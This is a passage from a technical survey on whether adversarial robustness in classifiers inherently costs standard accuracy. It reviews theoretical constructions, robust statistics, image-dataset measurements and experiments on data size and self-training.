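This rule is perfect on both sources, so the two accuracies now add up to 200%. The same photograph with a different marker counts as a different input, and each input again has one set of label probabilities. In the potato example, the marker would be the user's country. This remedy works only if the marker is available and reliable when the model is used. Nobody can supply a marker for an unnoticed change, such as a spurious correlation that no longer holds.

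### Why an attacker breaks this argument

The argument for a shared rule works because a rule's answer on one input affects accuracy only on that input. Under attack, a rule counts as correct on an input only if it answers correctly at every point the attacker can move that input to. Its answer at one point can therefore affect whether it counts as correct on many nearby inputs, so choosing the most probable label for each input separately may no longer give the best result.

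For example, a task might have only two inputs, 0 and 1. 0 makes up 60% of the data and is always negative, while 1 makes up the other 40% and is always positive. An attacker can move an input up or down by a limited distance, and the original label still counts as correct.

| Attacker's reach | Best standard accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Can one rule achieve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
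| At least 0.5 but less than 1 | 100% | 60% | Yes |
| 1 or more | 100% | 60% | No |

If the attacker's reach is below 0.5, a cut-off halfway between the inputs is safe from attack. At 0.5, the attacker can move both inputs to the same point, so no rule can protect both. A rule can still protect the 0 and answer correctly on an unaltered 1, so robustness is limited but does not reduce standard accuracy. Once the reach is 1 or more, protecting the 0 requires answering "negative" at 1 as well. The most robust rule then always answers "negative" and has a standard accuracy of 60%, while the perfectly accurate rule has a robust accuracy of zero.

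The attacker makes the best rule depend on how common each input is, as well as on its correct label. If 40% of the data were 0s and 60% were 1s, the most robust rule in the last row would always answer "positive", even though the correct label of each number had not changed.

In the last row, the attacker turns one input into another whose correct label is different, which is not a successful attack under some definitions of robustness. The CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues checked resemble the first row, although images they did not check may be closer together. A proof of an inherent trade-off has to establish a conflict like the one in the last row.

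### No guarantee without assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems do rule out any guarantee that a model will be accurate on whatever data it is given, however varied its training data were. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success does not change this, because a record of earlier problems is a dataset and the next problem is an unseen data point. Without an assumption connecting the problems, every possible next problem is equally consistent with the record. Goldblum and colleagues likewise accept that they cannot prove future datasets will have the structure they found in existing ones.

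A robustness guarantee therefore requires an explicit assumption about what stays the same when the data change. The assumption might be that a given slide image has the same label probabilities at a new hospital as at the old ones, or that no change the attacker is allowed to make alters the correct label. The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that a model with such a guarantee must have lower standard accuracy.

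## Proofs that robustness can cost accuracy even with unlimited data

A classical example of a provable price for robustness comes from statistics. Suppose someone measures a quantity n times, and the measurements scatter around the true value in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The mean of the measurements has variance σ²/n. The median, which is the middle measurement in order of size, has a variance of about

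πσ² / 2n

when n is large. Dividing the first variance by the second gives 2/π, or 64%, which statisticians call the median's efficiency. The median therefore needs about 157 measurements, 57% more, to be as precise as the mean of 100.

In return, the median protects against gross errors. If 99 measurements lie close to 10 and a typo turns the hundredth into 10,000, the mean jumps to about 110 while the median hardly moves. A single bad value can shift the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the good measurements as long as they are in the majority.

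Most of the 57% is avoidable. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a paper first published in 1964, described estimators that lie between the mean and the median. The one that now bears his name picks the value μ that minimises the sum of ρ((y − μ)/σ) over all measurements y, where

ρ(x) = x²/2 if |x| ≤ c, and c|x| − c²/2 otherwise.

Huber's mixture combines squared errors, which alone would give the mean, with absolute errors, which alone would give the median. A measurement within c standard deviations of μ counts as it does in the mean, and one farther away has no more influence than one at exactly c. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) notes that a very large c therefore gives the mean and a very small c gives the median. The usual choice, c = 1.345, has an efficiency of 95% on normal data, so it needs about 105 measurements to match the precision of the mean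 with 100. Gross errors can move the estimate without limit only if they make up at least half the data.

Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, proved that when a fixed share of the measurements are gross errors in the same direction, the median and Huber's estimator still settle on a wrong value, however many measurements there are. If 10% are far too high, the median ends up about 0.14 standard deviations above the true value. Tukey's estimator, which ignores differences among measurements beyond a certain distance, does approach the true value if the errors lie far enough away and the user has a good estimate of σ. It also has 95% efficiency at its usual setting.

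In all these comparisons, robustness requires extra measurements. On clean normal data, the mean and the median both approach the true value as n grows, so the median's disadvantage shrinks toward zero. The trade-off is therefore a resource trade-off rather than an inherent one.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The artificial task built by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, has an inherent trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

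- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that follows the sign of the average has a standard accuracy of 99.87%. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which also uses the strong feature, reaches 99.95%.

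Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. This is small compared with a weak feature's natural variation of 1, and far too small to change the strong feature from +1 to −1. The attacker subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average now almost always indicates the wrong label, so the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

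A linear classifier scores a label by adding up the features with weights. The attacker can lower the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a feature therefore raises that score by the feature's average agreement with the label, and the attack lowers it by ε. The strong feature adds 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average and loses 0.06, so it is worth using. A weak feature adds 0.03 and loses 0.06, so under attack it does more harm than good. Tsipras and colleagues call these robust and non-robust features. Both carry information about the label, so a developer who cares only about standard accuracy has good reason to use the non-robust ones too.

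More data does not stop ordinary training from using the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for the support vector machine, a standard linear method, when the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 0.04 when d = 10,000) and the perturbation budget is at least 2η. Ordinary training on the full distribution gives the classifier more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on the same distribution makes it ignore the weak features, and it then scores 95% on both.

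### Why no classifier can have both

A cleverer classifier might still combine the features in a way that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none does. If a classifier has standard accuracy 1 − δ and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p).

The proof needs only the attack already described, which does not depend on the classifier. Subtracting 2η from every weak feature of a positive input gives those features exactly the distribution they have in ordinary negative inputs. The strong feature is then the only difference between the two groups:

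| Strong feature | Share of attacked positive inputs | Share of ordinary negative inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| −1 | 5% | 95% | 1/19 |

Within each row, the classifier can't distinguish an attacked positive input from an ordinary negative one, so it answers "positive" equally often for both. That answer is correct for the attacked input and wrong for the ordinary one. In the first row, these correct answers are 19 times as common as the errors, and in the second row they are much rarer than the errors. The same argument applies to attacked negative inputs and ordinary positive ones. This proves the bound that the success rate under attack is at most p/(1 − p) = 19 times the ordinary error rate δ.

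A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches. Each additional point of standard accuracy above that lowers the limit by 19 points. Classifiers with standard accuracy between 95% and 100% can also nearly reach the limit. For example, one that follows the weak features on a random fifth of inputs and the strong feature on the rest has about 96% standard accuracy and 76% robust accuracy.

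The argument does not depend on training data, computing power or the form of the classifier, so the trade-off is inherent. As in the earlier conflicts between two data sources, the same input can need different answers, here depending on whether the attacker has altered it, and the input has no marker that shows this.

The result relies on judging answers by the original label. After the attack, a typical positive input has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. Among unaltered inputs with those values, negative labels outnumber positive ones by more than three million to one. If the correct answer were the most probable label of the altered input, the Bayes-optimal classifier would be right and the trade-off would disappear, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' example of alternating bands. Keeping the original label makes sense if the people who define the task ignore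 the weak features. For photographs, researchers can check this by asking people to relabel altered images.

### How the cost depends on the attacker

The theorem applies only when the attacker can reverse the weak features completely. With smaller budgets they may be the safer choice:

| Budget ε | Accuracy under attack, average of weak features | Accuracy under attack, strong feature |
|---|---|---|
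| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal classifier is still right about 99.1% of the time under attack, so there is hardly any conflict.

The trade-off also depends on how the attacker's budget measures changes. If the budget limits each feature separately, the attacker can move an input 100 times as far in a direction that involves all 10,000 weak features equally as along one feature. This makes rules that combine many features especially vulnerable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* examined linear classifiers for two bell-shaped classes, with an attacker who can shift the whole distribution, and found that the trade-off vanishes when Euclidean distance measures the shift. In the simplest case, where the noise is equal in every direction, the attacker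 can push inputs equally far towards the wrong side of any linear boundary, so the direction that best separates the classes without an attack is also best under attack.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a more general limit on the loss of accuracy for small budgets. They allowed every possible classifier and assumed that the frequencies of the two classes vary continuously and cross cleanly at the boundary between them. Under these assumptions, the distance between the most robust classifier's boundary and the Bayes-optimal boundary is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. Both labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes-optimal boundary, so moving the boundary slightly lowers standard accuracy only a little.

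This is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which also covers every classifier, because their strong feature takes only two values and their task therefore violates the continuity assumption. The guarantee may be weak for images, because the constant in front of ε typically grows in proportion to the number of features, and even a tiny CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values.

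### When every accurate predictor is sharp

One artificial task shows that an inherent trade-off is possible, but not what generally causes one. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, first released in 2024, traced it to how abruptly accurate predictors change their answers. For classifiers his argument is brief. Consider an input that the attacker can alter enough to change the classifier's answer. The old answer and the new one cannot both be right. If the old answer is wrong, the input counts towards the standard error rate, and if the new one is wrong, it counts towards the error rate under attack. Therefore

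standard error + robust error ≥ share of inputs within the attacker's reach of a different answer.

The averaging classifier from the earlier task changes its answer when the average crosses zero. The attacker can move the average by 0.06, which is enough to change the answer for 99.87% of inputs. The classifier's two error rates must therefore add up to at least 99.87%, and they actually add up to 100%.

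Bahmani proved a similar inequality for models that predict a number. Let the loss be half the squared error, and let the sharpness of a predictor f be

L(f) = E[max over allowed δ of (f(x + δ) − f(x))²],

the average squared change that an attacker can cause in its prediction. The sum of the standard risk and the robust risk is then at least L(f)/6. If the attacker can move every prediction by 6 units, for instance, L(f) is 36 and the two risks add up to at least 6.

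For a single predictor, the inequality shows only that the predictor is vulnerable if it is sharp. It implies a trade-off if every predictor with nearly the lowest possible standard risk is sharp, because a robust predictor must then be less accurate. If some near-optimal predictor is smooth, sharpness does not cause a trade-off.

Linear regression is an example of the first case. Suppose an outcome is the sum of 10,000 independent features, each with variance 1 and a weight of 0.01, plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.01 can move the correct formula's prediction by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Other linear formulas that predict nearly as well have almost the same weights, so they have the same weakness. By Bahmani's calculation, robustness requires a substantial loss of accuracy once the attacker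 can change each feature by well over 0.001. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the vulnerable formula.

Bahmani also derived a condition that must hold if robustness is to cost little. Define

C(ε) = max over predictors f of (variation of f across the data) / (average change in f that an attacker can cause),

where squared differences measure both quantities for numerical predictions. A predictor whose robust risk is close to the lowest possible standard risk can exist only if

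C(ε) + 2 ≥ constant × (variation of the outcomes) / (lowest standard risk).

When the outcomes vary widely and the best predictor is very accurate, the right-hand side is large. Some predictor must then vary greatly across the data while hardly changing near a typical input. This condition resembles a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary if its slope is small wherever there are data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the smooth predictor that satisfies it may be unrelated to the outcome.

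The condition is easier to meet when the data fall into separate clusters, because the predictor's output can then change in the empty space between them, which an attacker limited to small perturbations cannot reach. Whether photographs of different things form such clusters is partly an empirical question.

### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang and colleagues also measured the gaps in MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a selection of ImageNet classes), in addition to the CIFAR-10 gap described earlier. The table gives the distance between the closest images with different labels in each dataset, again as the largest difference in any one colour value.

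| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test–training pair | Training-set gap divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The last column divides by 2ε because the attacker can move both images of a pair towards each other. All four values are above 1, so the attacker cannot make any such pair meet.

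The figures leave out a few problem images. Yang and colleagues excluded three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, as well as three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. Identical images with different labels are rare in other datasets too. *OCCAM* (2024) reports none in CIFAR-10, three among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100 and eight among 40,000 from ImageNet. Such pairs do not create a trade-off, because any classifier gets one of the two images wrong even without an attacker, which lowers the best possible standard accuracy as well.

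Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class of the possible input nearest to the one it is given. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class, so the classifier is always right. If an attacker moves the input by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class. By the triangle inequality, it is more than 2r − r = r from every other class, so the classifier's answer does not change.

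With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other. The classifier's scores are the distances to the classes divided by r, so they change by at most 1/r per unit of distance. The theorem thus provides a smooth and accurate predictor, and in Bahmani's analysis a trade-off arises when no predictor of this kind exists.

Yang and colleagues concluded from the measurements and the theorem that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. Their theorem does not apply to the task built by Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in that task overlap. The weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so any combination of their values can occur with either label. Yang and colleagues consider separated classes the more realistic assumption.

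### What measured distances leave open

The theorem is about all images that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They argue that very similar images with different labels must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, and that high scores on those test sets should therefore be possible.

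The difference matters more than this suggests, because the artificial task with the proven trade-off would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task, each with 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels have about a 0.5% chance of differing by more than 4 in any given weak feature. The chance that none of the 10,000 differences exceeds 4 is about 4 in 10²¹. The sample contains about 625 million pairs with opposite labels, so the closest such pair is almost certainly more than 4 apart, which is over 60 times the budget of 0.06. New test inputs would be just as far from the training inputs.

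A classifier built from such a sample could label all 50,000 inputs correctly under every allowed attack. On new inputs, its robust accuracy would still be at most 19% if its standard accuracy were 99%. Individual inputs are far apart because their noise differs in thousands of features. The task is hard because the two classes' averages differ by only 0.06 in each weak feature, which is not apparent from the distances between inputs.

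Large gaps in a dataset are consistent with both the presence and the absence of an inherent trade-off, although this does not show that photographs resemble the artificial task. The same caution applies to related work by Bhagoji and colleagues, described in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023). They used optimal transport, a way to match two sets of points with the smallest total penalty, to estimate the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their estimates were below the errors of the best defences, but an estimate from a finite collection of images can miss overlap in the distribution they came from.

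Even if the classes are truly separate, a developer still has to find the robust classifier. The classifier in the proof compares an input with every possible member of each class, but a developer has only a sample. Comparing the input with the nearest training image from each class instead works much worse. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be much farther from another class than an attacker could move it, and still be closer to a training image from that class than to any from its own. For example, a white dog on snow may match a white cat on snow more closely, pixel by pixel, than it matches a black dog on grass.

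Yang and colleagues built demonstration networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, so neural networks can represent suitable rules. Learning a rule that works on new images is harder. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially, its accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images but 44% on the test images, so most of the failure on test images came from poor generalization. Experiments that vary the size of the training set can help to show how much of this gap comes from scarce data.

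### Fragile features in real images

Another approach is to look in real data for the features the theorem relies on, which predict the label but become unreliable under attack. Tsipras and colleagues did this by training linear classifiers to distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, as the comparison with ε predicts. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on only the most informative pixels and then added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. However, some of the weakest correlations may have arisen by chance in a limited sample, and a linear classifier cannot use shapes as a deeper network can.

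*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained neural networks on images that an attack had altered towards a wrong label, with that wrong label attached. To a person, the training set would contain, say, pictures of dogs labelled "cat". The networks still classified ordinary, correctly labelled images well. The alteration was the main thing that connected a picture to its new label, so it must have contained something that also helps to recognise real cats.

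Gorton and Lewis, however, explain the finding without assuming that the data contains fragile features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, which is called superposition. Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, and they interfere only slightly. An attacker can activate many features a little, so that their interference adds up and triggers a feature that is not in the image. The attacker's change to the image would then consist of small pieces of many useful features, which could be why networks learn from it.

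On this account, the trade-off would come from the network's limited size. When features share fewer neurons, the network is harder to attack but has room for fewer features, which would lower standard accuracy. A network with more neurons could be both robust and accurate.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. Interference between features was about twice as strong in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, but the results also suggested that more robust versions had less of it. They could not change superposition directly in a network of that kind, so they could not test whether it makes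 real image classifiers easy to attack.

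## Limited data, model size and computation as causes

A task can have a classifier that is both accurate and robust even if no learner can find it from a realistic number of examples. Trained models would then fall short of the best possible ones, and the shortfall could look like an inherent trade-off.

### A perfect rule that no learner can find

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed such a task and named their theorem "No Free Robustness". Every input has several large features and one tiny one:

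- Each large feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- A rule φ gives a label, +1 or −1, to every combination of large features. The rule is arbitrary, as if someone had tossed a coin for each combination.
- The tiny feature equals the label times δ, a small number such as 0.01.

A classifier can reach 100% standard accuracy here without any training by using the sign of the tiny feature, which always matches the label. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It rounds each large feature to +1 or −1, which undoes any small change, and then looks up the label in φ.

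The difficulty is that the learner has to discover φ from examples. For a training set of 50,000, the theorem uses 22 large features, which can combine in about 4.2 million ways. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the tiny feature to zero, so that only the large features carry information. The learner may remember the label of a combination it has seen, but on any other it is right half the time, as in Wolpert's theorem. Averaged over all rules φ, its robust accuracy is therefore at most

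1.2% + 98.8% × 1/2 = 50.6%.

For any learner and any training set size, the average stays below 51% if there are enough large features. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations. A learner that memorises labels and guesses the rest would need about 16 million examples to reach 99% robust accuracy with 22 large features, and about 17 billion with 32.

The theorem shows that robustness can require far more data, but not that it lowers standard accuracy. Robustness does lower standard accuracy if the attacker's budget is 2δ, because the attacker can then give the tiny feature the exact value it would have under the opposite label. On an unseen combination, a classifier that follows the tiny feature is always right without an attack and always wrong under one, while a classifier that ignores it is right half the time in both cases. Standard and robust accuracy on unseen combinations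 add up to at most 100%, so the learner has to trade one for the other. This is a resource trade-off, because it disappears once the training data cover all the combinations.

Like Wolpert's theorem, this one gives every rule equal weight, whether or not it has a pattern. The large features of photographs, such as the outline of a truck, probably predict the label in a more orderly way than a rule chosen at random would. If so, robust image classification may need more data than ordinary classification, but not exponentially more.

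Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough in a bounded space. Suppose there are d features between 0 and 1, and some classifier is perfectly robust when each feature can change by δ. A learner that copies the label of the nearest training example then reaches 99% robust accuracy at half that budget with

37 × (1/δ)^d

examples, where 1/δ is rounded up. For ten features and δ = 0.1, this is 370 billion.

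### Tests on real images

To measure the effect of data in practice, Prach and Lampert used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose scores cannot change by more than the input does. If the correct class leads by a wide enough margin, the answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same under any allowed change, which here meant a Euclidean distance of at most 36/255. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images with this guarantee, and it can be lower than the true robust accuracy but never higher.

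On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Smaller subsets got proportionally more training passes to keep computation the same. The full training set of 50,000 images gave about 62%. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 95% accuracy would take about 5 million images, but the gains may well shrink before then. On MNIST, the gains shrank at high accuracy, while on CIFAR-100, accuracy started close to chance and at first barely rose with more data.

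The networks were large enough to fit the data they had. On CIFAR-10, a robust network reached 93% certified accuracy on its training images, 31 points more than on test images. Prach and Lampert also designed a network that they could train for either standard accuracy or certified robustness by changing the loss function. It had 93.2% standard accuracy and no certified robustness when trained for the first goal, and 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy when trained for the second. The special design of robust networks therefore does not explain their lower standard accuracy.

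Another experiment looked for tiny but useful features like the one in the theorem. Principal components are directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from the most variation to the least. Prach and Lampert kept only some of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components and trained an ordinary and a robust network on what remained:

| Components kept | Share of variation | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | Robust network, certified accuracy |
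|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy using only these components. Even the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variation, gave 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals.

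The third row resembles the theorem's task because the researchers removed the components in between, leaving large features that generalize poorly and tiny ones that an attacker can erase. Both networks did nearly as well with components 1 to 512 as with complete images, so CIFAR-10 itself is a much milder case.

### How many more examples robustness needs

Robustness can need extra data even when the correct rule is simple. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two bell-shaped classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. They set the noise so that one training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. Against an attacker who can change each feature by ε, the number of examples needed is about

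ε²√d,

up to a constant and a factor of log d.

An example with 10,000 features shows why robustness requires more training examples. Each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has standard deviation 5. A learner with one positive example can use that example's feature values as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the correct label's score is then about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. Because the weights are mostly noise, their average absolute value is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and the classifier is almost always wrong.

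Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The average size of a weight falls to about 1.2, so the attack removes only about 5,800 of the 10,000 points. The classifier is almost always right with or without the attack. Noise in the weights has little effect on standard accuracy because it largely cancels out over thousands of features, but an attacker can exploit the noise in every weight at once.

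In this task, the extra examples produce robustness without reducing standard accuracy. The result helps explain why robustness is hard to achieve, but not why adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary images. The lower bound applies to every learner that knows nothing about θ in advance.

Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness can require no extra data when the features take only two values. If every feature is −1 or +1, rounding removes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robustness too. Linear classifiers cannot round, so they still need many more examples. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and adding a first layer similar to rounding greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate brightness matters. On SVHN, which has more than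 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

A recent theorem may seem to contradict these results. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. They start from a set of candidate rules and measure its richness by its VC dimension, D, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. If some candidate makes no robust errors, about

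D / (target error rate)

examples are enough, whatever changes the attacker may make. The learner trains robust classifiers on random subsets of the data, each containing about half the examples, and takes a majority vote.

The theorems are compatible because Hanneke and Shaeiri compare worst cases. In the "No Free Robustness" task, the candidates must include every possible φ, so D is about 4.2 million for 22 large features. Ordinary learning with those candidates would also need millions of examples if there were no tiny feature that revealed the labels. Robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning in this task because the tiny feature makes ordinary learning unusually easy. Photographs may be similar, since ordinary networks learn them from far fewer examples than we would expect from worst-case theory.

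### How correct examples can make a model worse

Adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when the altered inputs are correctly labelled. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) reported that it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The standard and adversarially trained models both classified every unaltered training image correctly, and the adversarially trained model also withstood attacks on all of them. The 7.9-point loss therefore came from poorer generalization to new images.

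Their 2020 paper analyses linear regression without noise, where a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has three features (a, b, c) and the correct output is 4a + 4c, so b is irrelevant. The training set has one example, (0, 0, 1), with output 4. An altered version, (1, 1, 0), also has the correct output 4. Many sets of weights fit these data, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

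| Training data | Weights for a, b, c | Average squared error on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original example only | 0, 0, 4 | 16 |
| Original and altered examples | 2, 2, 4 | 44 |

The last column applies when a and b are uncorrelated and have average squares of 1 and 10, respectively. The altered example shows that the weights of a and b must add up to 4, but not how to divide the 4. The learner splits it equally, which improves the weight of a but worsens the weight of b. A mistake in the weight of b adds more to the error because b varies more, so the error rises from 16 to 44.

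Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this harm depends on a mismatch between the learner's inductive bias and the data. If all features vary equally and independently, fitting correctly labeled altered examples never raises the standard error. The harm also disappears once the training examples determine every weight. Since the correct weights are both accurate and robust, the trade-off in this setting comes entirely from limited data.

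If CIFAR-10 works the same way, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this using between one fortieth and all of the training set, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added images. They concluded that enough data should close the gap, but this extrapolates beyond the 50,000 images they had, and they tested budgets only up to half the usual 8/255.

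### Why more data can also reveal a cost

Tsipras and colleagues ran similar experiments and drew a different conclusion. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, ordinary training reached 92.2% standard accuracy, while adversarial training reached 89.6% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255.

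Results on MNIST conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 lowered standard accuracy from 99.3% to 97.4%. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same budget but different starting weights, and found that adversarial training did not lower standard accuracy and improved it when there were few images. They attributed the earlier drop to training that had not yet converged. If they are right, the drop was a method trade-off.

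The CIFAR-10 studies mostly emphasise different parts of the same curve, which relates training set size to the accuracy gap between robust and standard models. Raghunathan and colleagues left their smallest subsets out of the main results because accuracy was so low, but noted that with about 100 images the robust model was sometimes slightly more accurate than the standard one. As the training set grows, adversarial training can thus help accuracy a little at first, then fall behind standard training, and then partly catch up.

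A mathematical model reproduces the later stages. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, analysed linear classifiers for two bell-shaped classes. They scored a classifier by its average margin, which measures how strongly it favours the correct label, instead of counting errors. Let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero in every feature, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If ε is below μ, the gap between robust and ordinary training first widens with more data and eventually shrinks to zero. The widening lasts at least until the number of examples reaches about

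2 (σ/μ)² ln(1 / (1 − ε/μ)),

when ε is close to μ. With σ = 10μ, that is about 460 examples for ε = 0.9μ and 920 for ε = 0.99μ. If ε is greater than μ, the gap keeps growing towards a positive limit, so no amount of data removes it.

More data can make a robust model worse in absolute terms. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the same task and found that when ε is slightly below μ, the robust model's loss on unaltered inputs can fall, rise and fall again as the training set grows. A finding that more data helps or hurts may therefore hold only for the range of sizes tested.

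The remaining disagreement is about whether the gap would persist with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the allowed changes to an input never alter the correct answer, and under that assumption the gap can close completely. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker changes which label is most probable, and a gap remains. The CIFAR-10 curves do not show which case applies, because a gap that shrinks towards zero and one that shrinks towards 2 points can look alike at 50,000 images.

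### Using images without labels

If limited data cause the loss of accuracy, unlabelled images may reduce it, and they are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary model on the labelled images and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones. It then adversarially trains a second model on both sets.

In the three-feature example, unlabelled inputs would show that b varies more than a. Robust self-training keeps the new model's predictions on ordinary inputs close to those of the ordinary model, while requiring the weights of a and b to add up to 4. With plenty of unlabelled inputs, it gives a weight of about 3.64 to a and 0.36 to b. The average squared error is about 1.5, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 44 after simply adding the altered example. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited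 unlabelled data, the method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its standard error.

They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
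| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images improved the robust model on both measures. They also helped the ordinary model, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The loss in standard accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, which supports the view that limited data cause part of it. The rest could be due to wrongly guessed labels, the training method or an inherent conflict.

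Adversarial training on rotations and small shifts of the image raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% even without unlabelled images, and adding them raised it to 95.8%.

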